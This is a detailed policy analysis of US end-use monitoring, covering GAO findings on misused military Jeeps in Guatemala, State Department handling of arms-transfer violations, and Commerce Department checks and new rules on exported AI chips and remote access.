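Between 2013 and 2018, the Defense Department gave Guatemala 220 Jeeps for task forces of police, soldiers and customs officials that fight drug trafficking near the border. On August 31, 2018, President Jimmy Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate of a United Nations-backed anticorruption commission, which was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. That day, seven of the Jeeps, fitted with weapons, circled the U.S. embassy and later parked in front of the commission's headquarters. The U.S. government regarded this as intimidation. A Guatemalan official denied that the patrol had anything to do with the commission.

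At least four more allegations followed. In October 2018, a press photograph appeared to show one of the Jeeps patrolling a university campus in Guatemala City, and in January 2019 people saw Jeeps patrolling the capital on two occasions. In October 2021, press and social media reports claimed that a task force had used the Jeeps against people protesting a mine in the town of El Estor. The evidence for this last allegation was weaker. The Defense Department could not establish where or when the photographs were taken, and Guatemala denied sending the Jeeps.

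In February 2019, after a policy review found repeated misuse, the Defense Department stopped giving the task forces equipment and training. It had signed an agreement to transfer 38 more Jeeps only five days after receiving the second allegation, but it held them back, and they were still in storage in Guatemala in September 2022. Officials said they had no authority to take back the Jeeps Guatemala was already using. In May 2022 they asked the Guatemalan government to move those Jeeps to the army. It agreed but had not done so by mid-July. The ban applied only to the task forces, so other aid continued. In the fall of 2022 the embassy announced a donation of $4.4 million in military equipment, including 95 vehicles, according to Air Force Times' *US-donated military vehicles misused in Guatemala, watchdog says* (2022).

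All five allegations concerned Jeeps supplied to one unit, but the State and Defense Departments had each entered only one, the embassy incident, in their spreadsheets of alleged violations. Defense staff added the El Estor allegation after GAO asked about it.

No official investigation took place because the State and Defense Departments each thought they were not responsible for one. Defense had supplied the Jeeps under a counternarcotics law that did not require Golden Sentry monitoring, so State concluded that it had no duty to investigate. Defense officials said that their department only reports allegations and that State investigates them. The departments also did not notify Congress of the five allegations, for the same legal reason.

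### Location checks and use checks

GAO's central finding was that Golden Sentry would probably not have detected the misuse even if it had covered the Jeeps. Defense officials told the auditors that the program verifies whether a recipient still has the equipment and protects it as agreed, and that it is not intended to verify how the recipient uses it. The Jeeps had not gone missing, so an inspector could have matched every serial number afterward without discovering the misuse. Similarly, an inspector who only counted chips would miss an unauthorized customer using them remotely.

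American officials checked Jeeps in Guatemala during fiscal 2021, including some at the unit involved in the earlier allegations, although the rules did not require them to. The El Estor allegation came in October 2021, the first month of the next fiscal year.

Routine monitoring sometimes shows equipment in use. Staff in Central America counted a social media post of an American-supplied airplane being loaded with COVID-19 vaccines as a check. They also counted five helicopters flying in an Independence Day celebration. But a government is happy to publicize uses like these, so more checks of this kind would reveal little about how it uses the same aircraft out of public view.

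The Defense Department has described the program inconsistently. Its guidance says that Golden Sentry verifies use. When a member of Congress asked after the embassy incident how the government would detect less obvious misuse, the department pointed to Golden Sentry. But in its written reply to GAO's draft, it acknowledged that inspectors are unlikely to see misuse because they don't observe military operations, and said that information about misuse was more likely to come from third parties. It also relied on recipients' promises and on their interest in buying more American weapons.

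Relying on third parties works only if someone follows up on what they report. In 2018, the Miami Herald reported that Honduran military police had used American-made rifles to injure and kill civilians. Neither the State Department nor the Defense Department investigated. State officials told GAO it was unclear whether the rifles came from a commercial sale or a Defense Department program. They referred GAO to the Blue Lantern staff, who had not determined this either. The Defense Department had given Honduras similar rifles, but it didn't answer GAO's questions about the case. State had not considered searching its own annual human rights reports for possible misuse of American equipment.

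According to DSCA's manual, agreements made since November 29, 1999 to sell or lease weapons must state that the United States may verify credible reports of unauthorized use. But it can use that right only if someone passes the report to an office that will investigate it.

### Lists with the wrong items

GAO also found that the three American offices in Central America worked from inaccurate lists of the items that needed enhanced monitoring. In El Salvador, 303 items required it, but the office had monitored only 35 because it wrongly thought the other 268 were exempt. In Honduras, the office made the same mistake with 70 night vision devices. A Defense Department spreadsheet showed that staff had completed all the required checks there from April to September 2021, but officials said the spreadsheet was probably wrong. Guatemala had no equipment that required Golden Sentry's enhanced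 checks, but staff there spent time on night vision devices that belonged under Blue Lantern.

Each office had drawn up its own list, and for years officials measured its performance against that list. An office could count all 35 items on time, receive a good assessment, and never look at the other 268. The rules made each office responsible for keeping its list accurate but assigned nobody to verify it.

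### From the embassy to Washington

The official process for handling a suspected violation is clear. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring (EUM) Focused Verification Checks (FVC)* (2019) requires the security cooperation organization to report it to DSCA and the State Department. The information can come from anyone, including a private citizen. DSCA gives the incident a number, keeps the master record and checks whether the report is complete and credible. State's Office of Regional Security and Arms Transfers then investigates, decides what the United States should do, and informs Congress if necessary. It should also update the Defense Department on the investigation, and Defense staff help apply any consequences.

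For its 2025 report on violations, GAO examined how this process worked between January 2019 and February 2025. Its 12 sample incidents and its visits to five countries illustrate how the process can fail. The figures on DSCA's tracker better indicate how often it does.

The tracker listed 158 incidents in February 2025. State officials said they learn of most potential violations through inspections by security cooperation organizations, rather than from partners, the press or DSCA's own visits. Intelligence revealed two incidents, and a contractor and a military program manager also reported potential violations. GAO found three incidents that were reported directly to State and were missing from the tracker.

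Reports often slowed down or stopped at the embassy. The Defense Department's manual requires staff to report every potential violation immediately, but State Department officials said they did not want to hear about every infraction, and they had never written down which ones staff should report. One official thought staff should report any failure to meet the security requirements for sensitive weapons, while another thought staff could deal with a hole in a fence on their own.

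Staff abroad used their own judgment about whether to report problems. In four countries, officials said they might first ask the partner to fix a security problem instead of reporting it. In 17 cases, State received the report more than a month after DSCA did. In one of GAO's examples, DSCA, the regional command and the local office gathered facts for so long that State heard about the incident more than a year after someone first identified it.

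Even a prompt report might not reach the right person at State. Some staff responsible for investigations had no access to the email account that received the reports. One official said he had learned of some incidents only by reading DSCA's tracker.

### Investigations without a procedure

State had no list of required steps for an investigation and no deadlines. Its Foreign Affairs Manual, which sets out who does what in the department, didn't assign investigations to any office. The arms transfers office had been handling them since about 2019, but in July 2024 the manual still made a different office responsible for reporting violations to Congress. State later deleted that provision without naming another office.

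As a result, similar incidents could receive very different treatment. In January 2023, State learned that a partner had moved military vehicles between its own units. Staff asked the embassy for information, read the transfer agreements and consulted lawyers. Within about two months, they concluded that the transfer was not a violation but needed correcting. In April 2025, they were still working with the partner to correct it.

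Two apparently more serious cases received less attention. In April 2022, State learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it. In February 2020, State received a report that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organization. Five years later, the case was still open and the official responsible could not remember it.

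### "Not documented" and "not investigated"

State can update the tracker with the progress and results of its investigations, but it often didn't. The table shows what the tracker contained in February 2025.

| | Open cases | Closed cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some information on State's progress or findings | 20 | 62 | 82 |
| No such information | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Total | 53 | 105 | 158 |

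State did not necessarily ignore the 76 cases without information. Officials told GAO that they look into every incident they hear about, and in at least two cases they had confirmed a violation but not entered the result. The Guatemalan incidents also show that officials can act on a problem without properly recording it. The Defense Department raised the embassy incident with Guatemala's defense minister at least twice and eventually cut off the task forces, but neither department recorded most of the allegations.

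But some of the incidents with missing entries may never have been carefully investigated. The missile case was marked closed on the tracker, though nobody at State could show that it had been investigated. When GAO asked for records on the 12 incidents it had selected, State could produce evidence of findings or actions for only two. Officials had to search old emails for information, which the department could lose when someone left. They couldn't say how many of the 158 incidents they had reviewed.

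Even closed cases often lacked a clear finding. Of the 105 closed cases, 62 had some information, but in 30 of those it was unclear what State had found, which leaves 32 with a clear finding. Of the open cases, 23 had been with State for more than three years.

### Three reports to Congress

Since January 2019, State has told Congress of three violations. It reported two in writing, both involving a hostile armed group's use of American vehicles. It briefed Congress informally on the third, which involved articles that a partner had not secured properly.

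State did not necessarily conceal more than 150 violations, because some incidents on the tracker turned out not to be violations and the law does not require a report on every minor security failure. But State must promptly report information that a substantial violation "may have occurred", and must immediately report any unauthorized transfer, however small.

State usually waited for more certainty than the law requires. Officials said they typically consider telling Congress only after they have confirmed a violation. They then consult lawyers and send a memorandum to an under secretary, who decides whether the violation is substantial. State took 30 weeks to make that decision and report the second vehicle incident. It also could not confirm that it had reported five apparently unauthorized transfers listed on the tracker. State had no current guidance on these decisions. The file on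 one of the three reported violations included a 1993 memorandum describing a procedure, but the officials GAO interviewed had never heard of it.

### Consequences for the partner

State can act once it reaches a finding. After one transfer violation, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. In another case, it wrote to a partner after confirming that the partner had flown fighter jets from unapproved bases.

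A finding of a substantial violation is much harsher, since it can end the recipient's eligibility for American weapons. Congress makes such a finding by joint resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Modifying or Ending Sales of U.S.-Origin Defense Articles*. If Congress has not passed a resolution, the President can preserve a country's eligibility for cash sales by certifying that a cutoff would significantly harm American security. A penalty this severe gives officials a reason to avoid calling a violation substantial.

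Most cases never came close to that decision. While State was investigating the 12 incidents in GAO's sample, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the partners involved. Some of these sales may have been wise anyway, since a security lapse at one base need not outweigh an alliance. But the officials could not consider findings that State had not reached or written down. In another case, by February 2025 the government was considering giving a partner more weapons, although State had not finished investigating whether the partner had tampered with a similar American weapon in November 2023.

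The findings often did not reach inspectors either. Under the manual, security cooperation organizations are supposed to monitor confirmed violations and take precautions against repeats, but several officials didn't know the status of cases in the countries they covered. One office had heard nothing from State and assumed the incidents it had reported were not violations. Its staff may have been right, but if State had confirmed a violation, they wouldn't have known to take precautions.

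### How much should officials leave to judgment?

Officials have good reasons not to escalate every problem. GAO itself accepts that a door with the wrong lock poses less risk than weapons in the hands of an unauthorized unit. An inspector who gets the lock replaced in a week may do more for security than one who sends a report to Washington. A Defense Department official told GAO that staff might not report badly secured night vision devices because a formal report could disrupt relations with the partner country. Inspectors need the host's cooperation to enter a storeroom, and some partners report their own losses, so a harsh response to minor problems could leave the United States knowing less.

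The Defense Department argued in 2022 that most end-use concerns come from misunderstandings about when a partner needs American permission, and that consultation usually resolves them. This may be true of many transfers between units, but it fits Guatemala poorly. The department's own review found that misuse there had continued after American officials raised the first incident.

Discretion also leaves the decision to people with a conflict of interest. The office that inspects a partner's weapons also manages arms transfers to that partner and has to work with the partner's officers every day. It may treat a violation as minor without knowing that another office, or a predecessor, saw the same thing last year. State officials said that prior violations would influence whether they considered a new one substantial, but they had not kept consistent records of them.

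John Lindsay-Poland, who coordinates Stop U.S. Arms to Mexico, read the findings more harshly. He told The Intercept that the failures were systemic and showed that the government wanted to sell weapons and not bother with the rest. GAO's evidence doesn't establish that motive. State officials repeatedly said that other duties left them little time for this work, which could explain a forgotten case as well as indifference could.

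The case for discretion is much stronger for how to respond to a problem than for whether to record it. An inspector could record that the partner used the wrong lock, ask for a replacement and recommend that Washington do nothing. Recording the problem carries some diplomatic risk, because a record can leak or reach Congress, but DSCA's 2019 policy provides a classified channel for sensitive reports. A short entry would let the next official see whether the partner had replaced the lock and whether the problem had recurred.

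### What has changed

GAO made six recommendations to State in 2025. State agreed with all of them, and all six were still open in June 2026, according to GAO.

| Recommendation | State's response |
|---|---|
| Tell Defense staff which incidents to report, and how soon | Working on it |
| Set required steps and deadlines for investigations | Plans guidance |
| Assign responsibility in the Foreign Affairs Manual | Plans to update the manual |
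| Document the status and findings of investigations | Plans procedures and guidance |
| Share the status and findings with DSCA and staff abroad | Plans procedures with the Defense Department |
| Set procedures for deciding what to report to Congress, and record each decision | Plans procedures and guidance |

On September 1, 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to give particular attention to documenting investigations and deciding what to report to Congress. Recommendations often stay open for a year or more, and State had implemented 84 percent of those GAO had made to it five years earlier, so the delay doesn't show that State will ignore these recommendations.

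Written procedures may not be enough without staff to carry them out. In 2023 State created a process for investigating reports that partners had harmed civilians with American weapons, and GAO's 2025 report on violations cited it to show that the department could assign such work and write guidance for it. By December 2024 State had received 617 reports through the process but had not completed an investigation of any that it considered credible, according to GAO's *Human Rights* (2025). A year later State said it no longer used the process, because no law required it and the department could not staff it adequately, but that it still tracked incidents of civilian harm. State can't drop its reports to Congress on end-use violations in the same way, because the law requires them.

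By June 2026, the Defense Department had carried out two of the five recommendations from GAO's Central America review, according to GAO. Regional commands must now check at least quarterly that the monitoring data are accurate and complete. Under a new handbook, the Defense Department will work with State to identify who should investigate an allegation about equipment outside Golden Sentry, such as the Jeeps. This should prevent both departments from declining to investigate, although they still have to decide case by case who will.

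In two of the other three recommendations, GAO asks the departments to set clear rules for recording allegations. The third, which GAO treats as a priority, is to evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how equipment is used. The Defense Department agreed to it in 2022, and in December 2025 its officials said they were still working with State to carry out the evaluation.

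## Commerce Department checks on exported computers and chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of AI chips, inspects goods abroad much more often than the State Department does. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, while State opened a little over 390 under Blue Lantern. But BIS covers a much wider range of goods, from chemicals and machine tools to thermal cameras and computers, and the report doesn't show how many of the checks concerned AI chips.

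### How a check works

Like State, BIS can check a foreign buyer before issuing a license or after the goods arrive. The later check, called a post-shipment verification, requires an official to visit the company.

BIS completed 1,786 post-shipment verifications in fiscal 2025 but only 54 pre-license checks. It processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 560 for every pre-license check. BIS therefore rarely visits a buyer while it can still refuse the license. One likely reason is that many dual-use exports need no license, so there is no application to delay.

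The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes how the department checks on exported goods. Export compliance specialists search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, and a supervisor approves their choices. The specialists can select exports that needed no license, which matters for chips because many foreign buyers don't need a license. The specialist then notifies the company, its government or both, and an American official arranges the visit with the US embassy. At the site, the official looks for the goods, collects evidence such as photographs, and recommends a rating. The specialist should record the result within five days, and the supervisor decides the final rating.

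A "favorable" rating means the buyer is complying with American rules, and BIS takes no further action. "Unfavorable" means the official found signs of a violation, such as diversion. The specialist must then put the parties on an internal watch list, which triggers closer review of future license applications, and open a lead for BIS's criminal investigators. "Unverified" means the official couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or had no office at its address.

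A BIS official arrives with less information than a Golden Sentry inspector, who has a central list of serial numbers. Specialists try to get the license, invoice and shipping documents from the exporter before the visit, but BIS doesn't require them to. Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS's records show what exporters have shipped over time but not what a data center should contain today.

### Officers and money

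BIS posts export control officers at US embassies and consulates, and they made about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal 2025. Under the Sentinel program, pairs of US-based special agents travel to countries that no officer covers.

In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had only 11 officers and one analyst, in 10 locations. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House subcommittee that the bureau had 12 officers and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If 12 officers made 88 percent of that year's checks, each made about 135, or more than two a week, in addition to traveling and writing reports. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. Kit Conklin, who wrote it, works for a risk and compliance company and favors automated location checks.

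The number of export control officers abroad has probably grown since then. Kessler testified in July 2026 that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*). The 25 may include staff who are not export control officers, so the number of officers has not necessarily doubled.

The additional posts are part of a request for $450 million in fiscal 2027, up from $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. The enforcement unit's budget would grow from $122 million to $301 million, and its staff from 299 positions to 669. Mondaq describes the request as adding 1,077 positions, but that is more likely the total, since the additions it lists come to only 425. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* says only that BIS is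 seeking 1,077 positions, not that all of them would be new.

BIS may not get the full amount. The administration requested $303 million for fiscal 2026, $68 million more than BIS had that year. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would leave BIS short of resources.

It is also unclear how many officers BIS needs. Its funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its needs one budget at a time. The inspector general recommended that BIS determine how many high-risk shipments to check. BIS refused, arguing that an "arbitrary number" would push staff to rush their visits. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets targets for checks in its annual performance plan.

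### What "less than 1 percent" means

Critics often say that BIS inspects less than 1 percent of exports. Conklin writes that the current system has "historically inspected less than 1 percent of goods", but he doesn't say which goods he is counting. If he means all American exports, the figure is correct, but the actual share is far below 1 percent.

According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), American companies made about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS selected 642 of them, or about one in 14,600, for a post-shipment verification.

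When the auditors made a similar comparison in their review of Russia and Belarus, BIS objected that it has no authority over most American exports and no reason to inspect others, such as farm products. The objection is fair, because a total of all exports counts a crate of soybeans the same as a rack of servers and so is a poor measure of how well BIS covers sensitive goods.

Licenses are a better basis for comparison, since the government requires them mainly for sensitive goods or buyers. In its 2004 review of post-shipment verification, GAO compared the checks with the licenses Commerce had approved for 14 "countries of concern", including China, India, Israel and Russia. The table shows how much the result depends on what the checks are compared with.

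| Post-shipment verifications | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 642 for China and Hong Kong, fiscal 2020–2024 | 9.35 million exports | 0.007% |
| 428 for countries of concern, fiscal 2000–2002 | 7,680 approved licenses | 6% |
| 1,786 worldwide, fiscal 2025 | About 30,500 license applications, calendar 2025 | 6% |

The 6 percent figures are somewhat too high, because BIS also checks exports that needed no license. One license can cover several shipments, so a visit may account for only some of the goods.

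The difference matters for deterrence. Suppose a smuggler makes 20 shipments and BIS picks shipments to check at random. Its chance of checking at least one of the smuggler's is about 71 percent if it checks 6 percent of shipments, but about 0.1 percent if it checks 0.007 percent. BIS doesn't choose at random, so the true chance depends on how well its specialists recognize a suspicious shipment.

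Neither basis shows how well BIS covers AI chips. To show that, BIS would have to publish how many sites abroad hold controlled chips and how many of those it has visited. Coverage by site could be much better than coverage by chip, because one data center can hold thousands of chips. If the chips were in 500 data centers, officers could visit every one with fewer than a third of the checks BIS made in fiscal 2025.

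### A duty to check every computer

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, Congress required a post-shipment verification of every powerful computer that American companies exported to certain countries. This is the closest precedent for inspecting every exported AI chip, because those computers were also commercial hardware that could have military uses.

Such a law determines which shipments to check, but it can't make another government allow more inspections. Commerce officials told GAO for its 2004 review that China limited the number of checks each year. Under such a limit, a duty to inspect everything may only produce a backlog.

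The law also has to define "powerful". Computers improve so quickly that a fixed performance threshold soon covers ordinary machines, and inspectors then visit equipment that poses little risk. A rule for accelerators would have the same problem. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of visits, but it could also exempt older chips that are still useful when a buyer connects thousands of them.

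### GAO's 2004 review

GAO also examined what officials did during their visits. It read the reports on all 428 checks in countries of concern, surveyed the agents who made such checks, and visited or spoke with 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia.

Officials had rated 82 percent of the checks favorable, but in 62 of those, no agent had inspected the item. For example, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras for demonstrations around the country. They found only one camera there and accepted the company's account of how it used the cameras. In 104 of the 428 checks, officials visited the importer's office instead of the company using the goods, but still rated 57 of those checks favorable.

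Inspecting the goods isn't always enough, if the allegation about stand-in equipment in the Super Micro case is true. Kessler cited the March 2026 indictment to Congress that July but mentioned no convictions.

Of the licenses GAO reviewed, 99 percent carried conditions on what the buyer could do with the goods. But nine of the 25 companies told GAO that American officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify them. Only five had a copy. When GAO asked one Indian company for the conditions, the company produced its sales contract because its representative thought the conditions were the terms of the sale.

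Some of these conditions relate to current concerns about remote access. One standard condition that GAO cited prohibited connecting the equipment to a wide-area network without the US government's permission.

Many agents also lacked the technical knowledge to verify conditions. More than three-quarters of the 26 who answered GAO's survey had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security and several other fields, which together accounted for 89 percent of the checks in countries of concern. About two-thirds of the agents found it easy to assess the conditions on digital computers, but most had more trouble with information systems and software. This suggests that an ordinary agent could check whether a data center has its chips but would need help finding out how they are used.

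Commerce showed that it could provide such help. In February 2003, a team of engineers spent a day learning about semiconductor manufacturing tools that an American company had exported to China. They then inspected the equipment and concluded that the Chinese company had complied with its license. GAO did not report the cost, but it would be hard to routinely assign a team of engineers to a single license.

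Access depended heavily on the host government. China limited the number of visits and required Commerce to follow set procedures for arranging them. India had kept officials out of some facilities, but in May 2003 it let them into every one they asked to see. Russia did not require notice of the checks, although some Russian government bodies wanted advance clearance. Hong Kong let American officials check whatever they wanted.

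Even an unfavorable check had little effect on later licenses. Commerce put 53 companies on its watch list after 81 unfavorable checks around the world, but those companies could still receive American goods. A senior official told GAO that an unfavorable check was only the opinion of two individuals, while a licensing decision was the agreed view of several agencies. Commerce officials also said that none of their closed enforcement cases had started with a post-shipment check.

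Commerce replied that GAO expected too much of the checks, because a visit can't guarantee what happens to an item afterwards. It also cited a check in which officials found that a buyer was diverting crime-control equipment to China, which led Commerce to deny a later license. GAO noted that Commerce's own guidance called the checks the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export.

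The limit Commerce described still applies. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) argues that BIS should monitor approved buyers of AI chips continuously, with help from the intelligence agencies, instead of relying on one-off checks.

### What has changed since 2004

The biggest change is that officers who live abroad now make most of the post-shipment checks, which gives them more chance to get to know local companies and officials. In 2003, agents based in the United States made most of the checks, and Commerce had enforcement attachés in only two countries, China and the United Arab Emirates.

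Commerce also changed its procedures while GAO was finishing the review. It told agents to bring the license conditions to every check, and it planned to make exporters give buyers the conditions in writing. It said checks like the ones GAO had criticized would no longer count as favorable. By December 2003, only two agents had received training. The inspector general's 2026 audits did not test whether officers now have the technical knowledge they need.

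Those audits show that BIS still has trouble selecting checks and following up on them. Most of the eight specialists who chose the checks related to Russia and Belarus did not mention to the auditors that they used BIS's targeting guidelines, and one was unfamiliar with them. One specialist searched the past 12 months of shipments, and another searched the past five years. They sorted through millions of records by hand, often in spreadsheets. A senior official compared the work to looking for a needle in a haystack. The inspector general had found similar inconsistencies in 2020, and BIS responded with guides that covered only how to enter data.

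The auditors also found that 111 of the 157 checks they reviewed lacked shipping records or other evidence in BIS's case system. Specialists later supplied documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the report of the visit. Supervisors had therefore decided some ratings without seeing the evidence.

The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks for China and Hong Kong had stayed open for months or years. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. For most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit but the specialist had not submitted the result for closure. In 13 cases the delay kept a company with a bad result off the watch list. Managers learned of the open checks only from the auditors, because the system doesn't send reminders and supervisors have to look at each record individually. Golden Sentry's database,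 by contrast, flags overdue inventories, even if nobody acts on them.

BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations on China but rejected their conclusion that its enforcement there was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of its work. Kessler points to penalties, which rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. That increase is weak evidence that enforcement has improved broadly, because a few cases can dominate the total. Of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025, $95 million came from one company, Cadence Design Systems. The penalties also don't show whether the checks contributed, and the auditors found that BIS still had no real way to measure how much the checks improve compliance.

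A 2025 law should at least give Congress more information. It requires BIS to report every year on end-use checks and license applications that involve companies on certain restricted lists, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

### When BIS can't complete a check

BIS officials fail to complete a check more often than they find a violation. Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, they rated 94 unverified and 38 unfavorable. BIS cited the combined share, almost 20 percent, as evidence that the checks work, although an unverified rating may only mean that officials could not reach anyone at the site.

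The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't force a foreign company to admit an inspector, but it can penalize refusal by putting the company on the Unverified List. This list names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through a check. BIS publishes it, unlike the watch list, to warn American exporters to take extra care before selling to anyone on it. The next step is to add the company to the Entity List, which means exporters need a specific license to supply it. Between April and December 2025, BIS reports, it granted only 16 new licenses to supply companies on that list.

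In October 2022, BIS adopted a timetable for moving companies onto the Unverified List, and then onto the Entity List, when it could not carry out a check. The policy gives governments a reason to stop blocking inspections, because their companies may lose access to American goods. The United States had put similar pressure on Saudi Arabia over night vision devices in 2011.

BIS approved 62 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022, 238 in fiscal 2023 and 174 in fiscal 2024. It adopted the policy in the first month of fiscal 2023. The rise that year is consistent with better Chinese cooperation but doesn't prove it. The figures combine mainland China with Hong Kong, which was already open to American inspectors in 2003, and they include checks that officers never made. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions during fiscal 2023, which would have made visits easier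 under any policy.

One group of 26 additions to the Entity List included parties that BIS accused of evading American end-use checks, according to Export Compliance Daily. But BIS specialists often failed to take the first step of nominating a party for the Unverified List. None of the 29 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 led to a listing, and only eight of 65 did in fiscal 2023. BIS's guidelines don't require a nomination in every case, but specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated parties in 19 of the cases.

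In one of these cases, a company ignored the request for a check and turned out to have no premises in Hong Kong, where the shipping records placed it. The export control officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover. A listing might not have hurt the people behind such a company much, since they could register another company under a new name. The threat of listing is stronger against an established data center operator, which can't easily change its name or move its buildings and will probably want more American chips.

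## Rules and bills on checking AI chips abroad

BIS can penalize a foreign company that turns its inspectors away, but it has few inspectors. Since 2024, the US government has considered several ways to make chip sellers and data centers do more of the checking. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Who has to do what | American right to enter a data center |
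|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Validated End User program | Created October 2024, removed November 2026 | Data centers log their chips and report twice a year | Yes, by agreement with the operator |
| Draft rule reported in March 2026 | Apparently dropped | American officials visit very large installations | Site visits planned |
| BIS rule on remote access | In force since November 19, 2026 | Exporters and data centers check customers' ownership | No new right |
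| Chip Security Act | In the defense bill, not yet law | Exporters equip chips for tracking and report diversion | No |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | In the defense bill, not yet law | Congress reviews certain sales in advance | No |

### Approved data centers

BIS usually decides on each license application separately, but exporters can ship to a validated end user, a foreign company that BIS has already vetted, without applying each time. BIS created a version of the validated end user program for data centers in October 2024, according to The Paypers' *BIS issues interim final rule* (2025). An approved operator had to keep an inventory log of its chips, report to BIS every six months and accept reviews, including visits by American officials. BIS could withdraw its approval if the operator broke the terms.

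Under the program, as under Golden Sentry, the recipient accepted inspection in exchange for the goods. But the operator's promise didn't bind the host government, which could still have kept the officials out. An operator in a country where American chips needed no license also had nothing to gain from the program.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule split the program in two. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere, if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in those countries. Other companies could get approval for specified places, up to a specified size. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the split took account of how many parties a data center can involve. Different companies may own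 the building, guard it, own the servers and use them. An inspector might need one company to open the door and another to hand over the customer list, whereas in a military storeroom the same army usually does both.

The revised program had little time to operate. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The November 2026 rule removed the data center program but kept the general program for validated end users, the National Law Review reports.

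In March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft rule that provided for site visits to very large installations. Press accounts disagreed on how many chips would trigger a visit. The draft apparently went no further. BIS did not replace the AI Diffusion Rule until November, and the National Law Review's detailed account of the replacement mentions no site visits. Visiting only the largest sites would have suited a bureau with few officers, but it would have given smugglers a reason to use smaller sites.

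### Renting chips instead of buying them

The November rule deals mainly with remote access. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not say then whether the phrase covered a Chinese company that rented chips in another country. As a result, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centers there sold computing power to customers in China.

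BIS first responded with warnings and license conditions. In May 2025 it told exporters to be suspicious of data centers that trained AI models for Chinese companies, because the models might be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for selling certain chips to China itself. The buyer had to screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, so BIS relied partly on Chinese companies to enforce American restrictions.

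The November rule uses a numerical threshold. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data center that gives companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". To calculate a chip's score, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

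989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

TechCrunch put the threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Half as many chips would reach it if each had twice the score. The threshold is fairly low compared with those in earlier rules. One exception in the AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship chips with a combined score of up to 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s, to a single eligible buyer each year without a license.

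An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing chips among buildings that are networked to work as a single pool. Such sites count as "linked data centers", and their capacity is added together, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But a Chinese company that rented 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold, as long as it didn't combine the chips.

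### Who has to check the customers

The exporter does most of the checking. It must obtain information from the data center about how it screens its customers, including whether anyone in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to have "knowledge" of a restricted use and needs a license. Refusing to answer therefore has consequences, as it does under Blue Lantern, but here a private seller asks the questions instead of an embassy official.

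The exporter may also have to look beyond the data center's immediate customers. Holland & Knight points out that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer uses the computing power to train models for a Chinese company. The exporter may have no contract with the customer or the Chinese company and has to depend on what the data center knows.

These duties continue after delivery. An exporter that ships chips without a license must tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need authorization from BIS. Suppose a data center in Norway buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The operator would need a license before renting them out, even though the chips hadn't moved. If it didn't apply, BIS would need a tip, intelligence or customer records to find out, because a count would still find all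 2,000 chips in place.

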